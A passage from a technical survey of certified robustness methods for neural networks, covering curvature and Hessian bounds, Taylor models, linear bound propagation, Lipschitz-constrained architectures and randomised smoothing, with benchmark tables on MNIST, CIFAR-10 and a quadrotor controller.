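The gradient bound takes a single gradient at x and assumes the worst about everything else. Singla and Feizi use a limit on the curvature in a different way, which lets them evaluate the gradient at other points too. They look for the closest point x′ at which the margin is zero by minimising

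½‖x′ − x‖² + η f(x′)

over all x′, for a chosen number η. At any point on the decision boundary, f(x′) is zero and only the squared distance remains. The minimum over all points can't exceed the value at the closest boundary point, so every η gives a lower limit on half the squared distance.

This limit is valid only if we find the expression's global minimum, which the curvature limit makes possible. The expression's Hessian is I + ηH. If the downward curvature of f never exceeds L₁, this matrix has no negative eigenvalue for any η between 0 and 1/L₁, so the expression is convex and gradient descent finds its global minimum. Singla and Feizi try up to 30 values of η and take up to 20 gradient steps for each.

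If the minimum for some η lies on the decision boundary, it is the closest adversarial example and the certificate is exact. In the small network, the minimum reaches the boundary at η = 0.062, well below the limit of 1/3.079 = 0.325, so the method certifies the full distance of 0.174.

For larger networks, Singla and Feizi get the curvature limit by replacing each factor in the path formula for the Hessian with its largest possible size. They tested fully connected networks on MNIST with 1,024 units in each hidden layer. Training penalised the curvature limit and also used adversarial examples from a similar optimisation. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 1.58, equal to a change of 0.056 in every pixel. The exact certificates come from separate sigmoid networks trained with the curvature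 penalty alone.

| Layers | Certified accuracy, curvature method | Best rival method | Images with an exact certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.8% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 44.7% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 44.7% | 19.5% |

The rival methods train a network on computed limits for each unit or on a convex region containing all possible outputs. They also had lower accuracy on clean images, at most about 90% compared with 96% to 99%. By default, Singla and Feizi computed each certificate only against the class with the second-highest score, so another class could in principle be closer.

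The results depended heavily on the curvature penalty. After ordinary training, the average certified radius fell from 0.485 with two layers to 0.069 with three and 0.005 with four. CROWN, a method that bounds each unit with straight lines, certified 0.284, 0.246 and 0.195 on the same networks. With a small curvature penalty, the curvature certificates rose to between 0.85 and 1.08, more than twice those of CROWN. The penalty therefore both flattens the network and steers training towards weights for which the composed limit is close to the true value.

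### Curvature certificates on CIFAR-10

Singla and Feizi's curvature limit applies to one score at a time and takes a lot of computation on convolutional layers. *Compositional Curvature Bounds* solves both problems and also covers residual blocks. The researchers compared networks trained with a penalty on the new limit with networks trained to have large margins relative to their Lipschitz constants. They also added the penalty to SLL, a design that keeps every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. The last three columns of the table give certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii.

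| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional and 2 full layers | Lipschitz margin | 58.6% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| 6 convolutional and 2 full layers | Curvature | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| 6 full layers | Lipschitz margin | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| 6 full layers | Curvature | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| 3 convolutional and 1 full layer | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
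| 3 convolutional and 1 full layer | SLL and curvature | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

With standard training, the first two networks had a certified accuracy of zero at every radius. The curvature penalty helped most at the larger radii, though it lowered the SLL network's clean accuracy by four percentage points.

SLL also shows how to keep L₁ from growing exponentially with depth. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the products in the curvature rule are also at most 1, and L₁ is the sum of the layers' own curvature limits, which grows in proportion to depth.

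For a network of six full layers with a clean accuracy of 56.2%, the certificates proved that robust accuracy at a radius of 0.14 was at least 47.2%, and proofs that attacks succeed showed that it was at most 49.7%. An ordinary PGD attack gave a slightly tighter upper bound of 48.5%, so the attack proofs added little in this case.

### Splitting the region into boxes

When a bound over the whole region is too loose, branch and bound divides the region into boxes and calculates a separate bound for each. Halving the size of a box halves the error term of the value bound, but divides the gradient bound's quadratic term by four and the Hessian bound's cubic term by eight. Higher-order bounds therefore tighten faster as the boxes shrink.

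Entesari and Fazlyab tested this on a simulated quadrotor drone. A network with 6 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 tanh units each and 3 outputs (about 1,400 parameters) steers the drone past two obstacles towards a target. The task is to enclose every position and velocity the drone could reach within one second, starting from anywhere in a given box. The tolerance is the largest gap allowed between the upper and lower limits on each quantity.

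| Tolerance | Method | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient bound | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | Best of all three bounds | 120,000 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | Gradient bound | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | Best of all three bounds | 435,000 | 531 s |

Using the Hessian reduced the number of boxes by 87% at the looser tolerance and 73% at the stricter one. But each box took about three times as long, because the program had to compute a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue. At the stricter tolerance, the saving in time was smaller than the variation between runs. The program ran only on the CPU, and Entesari and Fazlyab expect it to run considerably faster on GPUs.

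In a similar test, Sharifi and Fazlyab had compared the gradient bound with the value bound. The gradient bound reduced the number of boxes from 4.89 million to 0.93 million and the time from 679 to 386 seconds. With more accurate Lipschitz constants, it needed only 0.46 million boxes and 181 seconds. These constants took seven seconds to compute instead of a fraction of a second, but the extra time was worthwhile because the program used them in every box.

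### Why ReLU networks allow only the value bound

The gradient jumps at a ReLU crease, so no finite L₁ can bound its rate of change. The value bound still works because the slope stays bounded. For example, the margin 1 − 50 max(0, x − 0.05) has only zero derivatives at x = 0, even though the class changes at x = 0.07. Its Lipschitz constant is 50, so the value bound certifies a radius of 1/50 = 0.02 around x = 0. This is less than a third of the true distance, but the guarantee is valid because the constant includes the slope of the unit that is inactive at x = 0.

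Replacing ReLU with a sharp softplus curve makes L₁ finite but very large. With α = 1,000, the curvature of this margin can reach 50 × 250 = 12,500. The gradient bound then certifies a radius of only 0.013, smaller than the value bound gives, even though the slope at x = 0 is almost zero. A softer curve would reduce L₁, but the certificate would then apply to a noticeably different network.

The required smoothness depends on the bound. The ELU activation function equals z for positive inputs and eᶻ − 1 for negative ones. Its slope is continuous, but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero, so it has a finite L₁ but no finite L₂. The rules in *Compositional Curvature Bounds* can still apply to ELU because they bound changes in the Jacobian and don't require a second derivative.

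For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi avoid the problem by constructing a quadratic function that lies below the margin everywhere and calculating a certificate from it.

### Taylor models with interval remainders

Instead of multiplying worst-case constants, we can carry an explicit error range through the network. A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an interval that is certain to contain the remainder over a given region. Suppose that the input of a tanh unit is 0.5 + s, where s lies between −0.2 and 0.2. To first order, the output is

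0.462 + 0.786s + a number between −0.0154 and 0.

The upper limit on the remainder is zero because tanh curves downwards throughout this range.

In the small network, let both inputs change by up to 0.1. Each hidden unit then has a Taylor model of this form. Combining them with the output weights 2 and −1 gives

0.462 + 0.786δ₁ + 2.359δ₂ + a number between −0.0308 and 0.0154.

The margin is therefore at least 0.117, which proves that no such attack succeeds. If we keep only the range of each unit's output, A is at least tanh(0.3) and B is at most tanh(0.7), so the lower bound on the margin falls to −0.022, which is too low to rule out an attack. These two extremes can't occur together, because A is lowest when x₁ is low and B is highest when x₁ is high. The polynomial in the Taylor model is essential because it preserves this dependence on x₁.

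In a deeper network, each layer adds its own remainder, and the calculation assumes that each remainder can take its worst value independently of the others, so the error range can grow quickly. Sharifi and Fazlyab expand the whole network at once partly to avoid this, but their method then needs many boxes. On random tanh networks with two inputs, the running time of their method rose from 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer to 47.5 seconds with three. A tool based on Taylor models took 0.02 and 0.13 seconds.

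Most applications involve networks that control physical systems, since these networks often have few inputs and smooth activation functions. The network's output affects the system's next state, which becomes the network's next input, so an error range has to remain useful over many rounds. Verisig 2, a tool for such systems, builds a Taylor model for every neuron.

A Taylor model can also describe the physical system instead of the network. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) prove that a network approximates a system's equations to within a stated error. In each box of inputs, they replace the equations with a first-order expansion and a range for its remainder. A separate program searches for an input at which the network differs too much from this simplified version. If it finds one, they check whether the network also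 differs too much from the original equations there. If it doesn't, the expansion was too coarse and they split the box. They applied the method to systems with up to seven dimensions.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues study networks that mark out a set of safe states. To prove that a controller can always keep the system inside this set, they have to bound the network's gradient as well as its output. They bound the slope of each activation function between two straight lines, then combine the layers' Jacobians step by step to get linear upper and lower bounds on each gradient entry throughout a region. Any such bound on the gradient also gives a local Lipschitz constant, which the value bound needs.

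### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation, the method behind CROWN, encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the range of the unit's possible inputs. It then combines these lines through the layers into linear upper and lower limits on the output. The lines don't have to match the gradient at x, as a Taylor expansion does, so they can fit the whole region better. The method also handles ReLU, because it doesn't need the activation function to be differentiable.

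For the small network and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, we can use the straight line between the ends of the curve as a lower bound for A, and the tangent at 0.5 as an upper bound for B. This gives a lower bound of 0.121 on the margin, which is its exact minimum, whereas the Taylor model gave 0.117. The same choice of lines certifies the full ℓ∞ distance of 0.132. The bound is exact because the network has a single hidden layer and the attack ends where both lines touch their curves. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the curves accumulate.

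The faster method can depend on how much splitting the problem needs. In one step of a small control problem, Sharifi and Fazlyab found that CROWN reached the required accuracy without splitting the region but took 3.3 seconds, while the gradient bound needed 3.5 boxes on average and took 0.04 seconds. Entesari and Fazlyab describe GenBaB (2025) as a tool that combines linear bounds with splitting for smooth activation functions, but they do not compare their method with it.

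### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

Designers can also fix the Lipschitz constant before training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews networks built from layers that never enlarge a change in their input. If the network has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between two class scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2. The certified radius is then the smallest margin divided by √2, which takes only a forward pass to compute.

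Training still has to produce large margins. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of 0.07. A network with its constant fixed at 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

One way to fix the constant is to require orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A penalty can push the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it, so most designs calculate the weights from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives a suitable matrix. LipNeXt (2026) instead uses an optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal at every step, and has reached a billion parameters.

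The value bound is tight only where the network's slope stays close to its limit along the whole path to the boundary. A network built with a slope limit of 1 still gets small certificates if its slope is usually much lower. Attention layers pose a separate problem. They multiply functions of the input together, so their slope has no upper limit. Designers can replace the multiplication with a bounded operation, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

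More training data also increases certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, whatever its activation functions. It classifies many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common answer. Averaging over the noise makes the probability of each answer a smooth function of the input and limits how fast it can change. If the most common answer has probability p, the certified ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

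We can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a probability we choose. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.5σ. Raising the radius to 3.8σ takes 100,000 copies. More noise also increases the radius, but makes the image harder to recognise.

Singla and Feizi proved that smoothing also limits a network's curvature. In their MNIST tests, curvature certificates gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing for networks with two or three layers. They caution that the two results aren't directly comparable, because the curvature guarantee is deterministic while the smoothing guarantee is probabilistic.

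### Cost, size and numerical errors

The table compares the methods by the work they need for each input and by the largest networks in the studies above. These network sizes are examples and don't show the largest size each method can handle.

| Method | Guarantee | Work for each input | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound with composed constants | Certain, but loose in deep networks without special training | One gradient for each rival class | 4 million parameters (2024) |
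| Hessian bound with splitting | Certain, to a chosen tolerance | Minutes, for hundreds of thousands of boxes | 1,400 parameters (2026) |
| Linear bound propagation | Certain, and tightest over small regions | A pass through the layers for each region | 3 million parameters (2020) |
| Built-in Lipschitz constant | Certain, but loose where the network is flatter than its limit | One forward pass | 1 billion parameters (2026) |
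| Randomised smoothing | Holds with a chosen probability | Thousands of forward passes | Any network that can be run that often |

Exact verification doesn't scale in the same way, because deciding whether any perturbation up to a given size changes a ReLU network's prediction is NP-complete. No known method can do it efficiently in every case.

All these certificates guarantee that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. If the network misclassifies the original image, the certificate shows only that nearby images get the same wrong label.

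A correct theorem can still give a false certificate if its constants are computed inaccurately. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a matrix's spectral norm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. It approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Singla and Feizi used 25 iterations, so this concern also applies to their curvature bounds. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration as a safer alternative because it approaches the norm from above.

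Rounding errors can have the same effect. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable faults in the published code of one certified training method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but some of those certified images had adversarial examples within that radius. LipNeXt trains at reduced numerical precision to save computation, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process.
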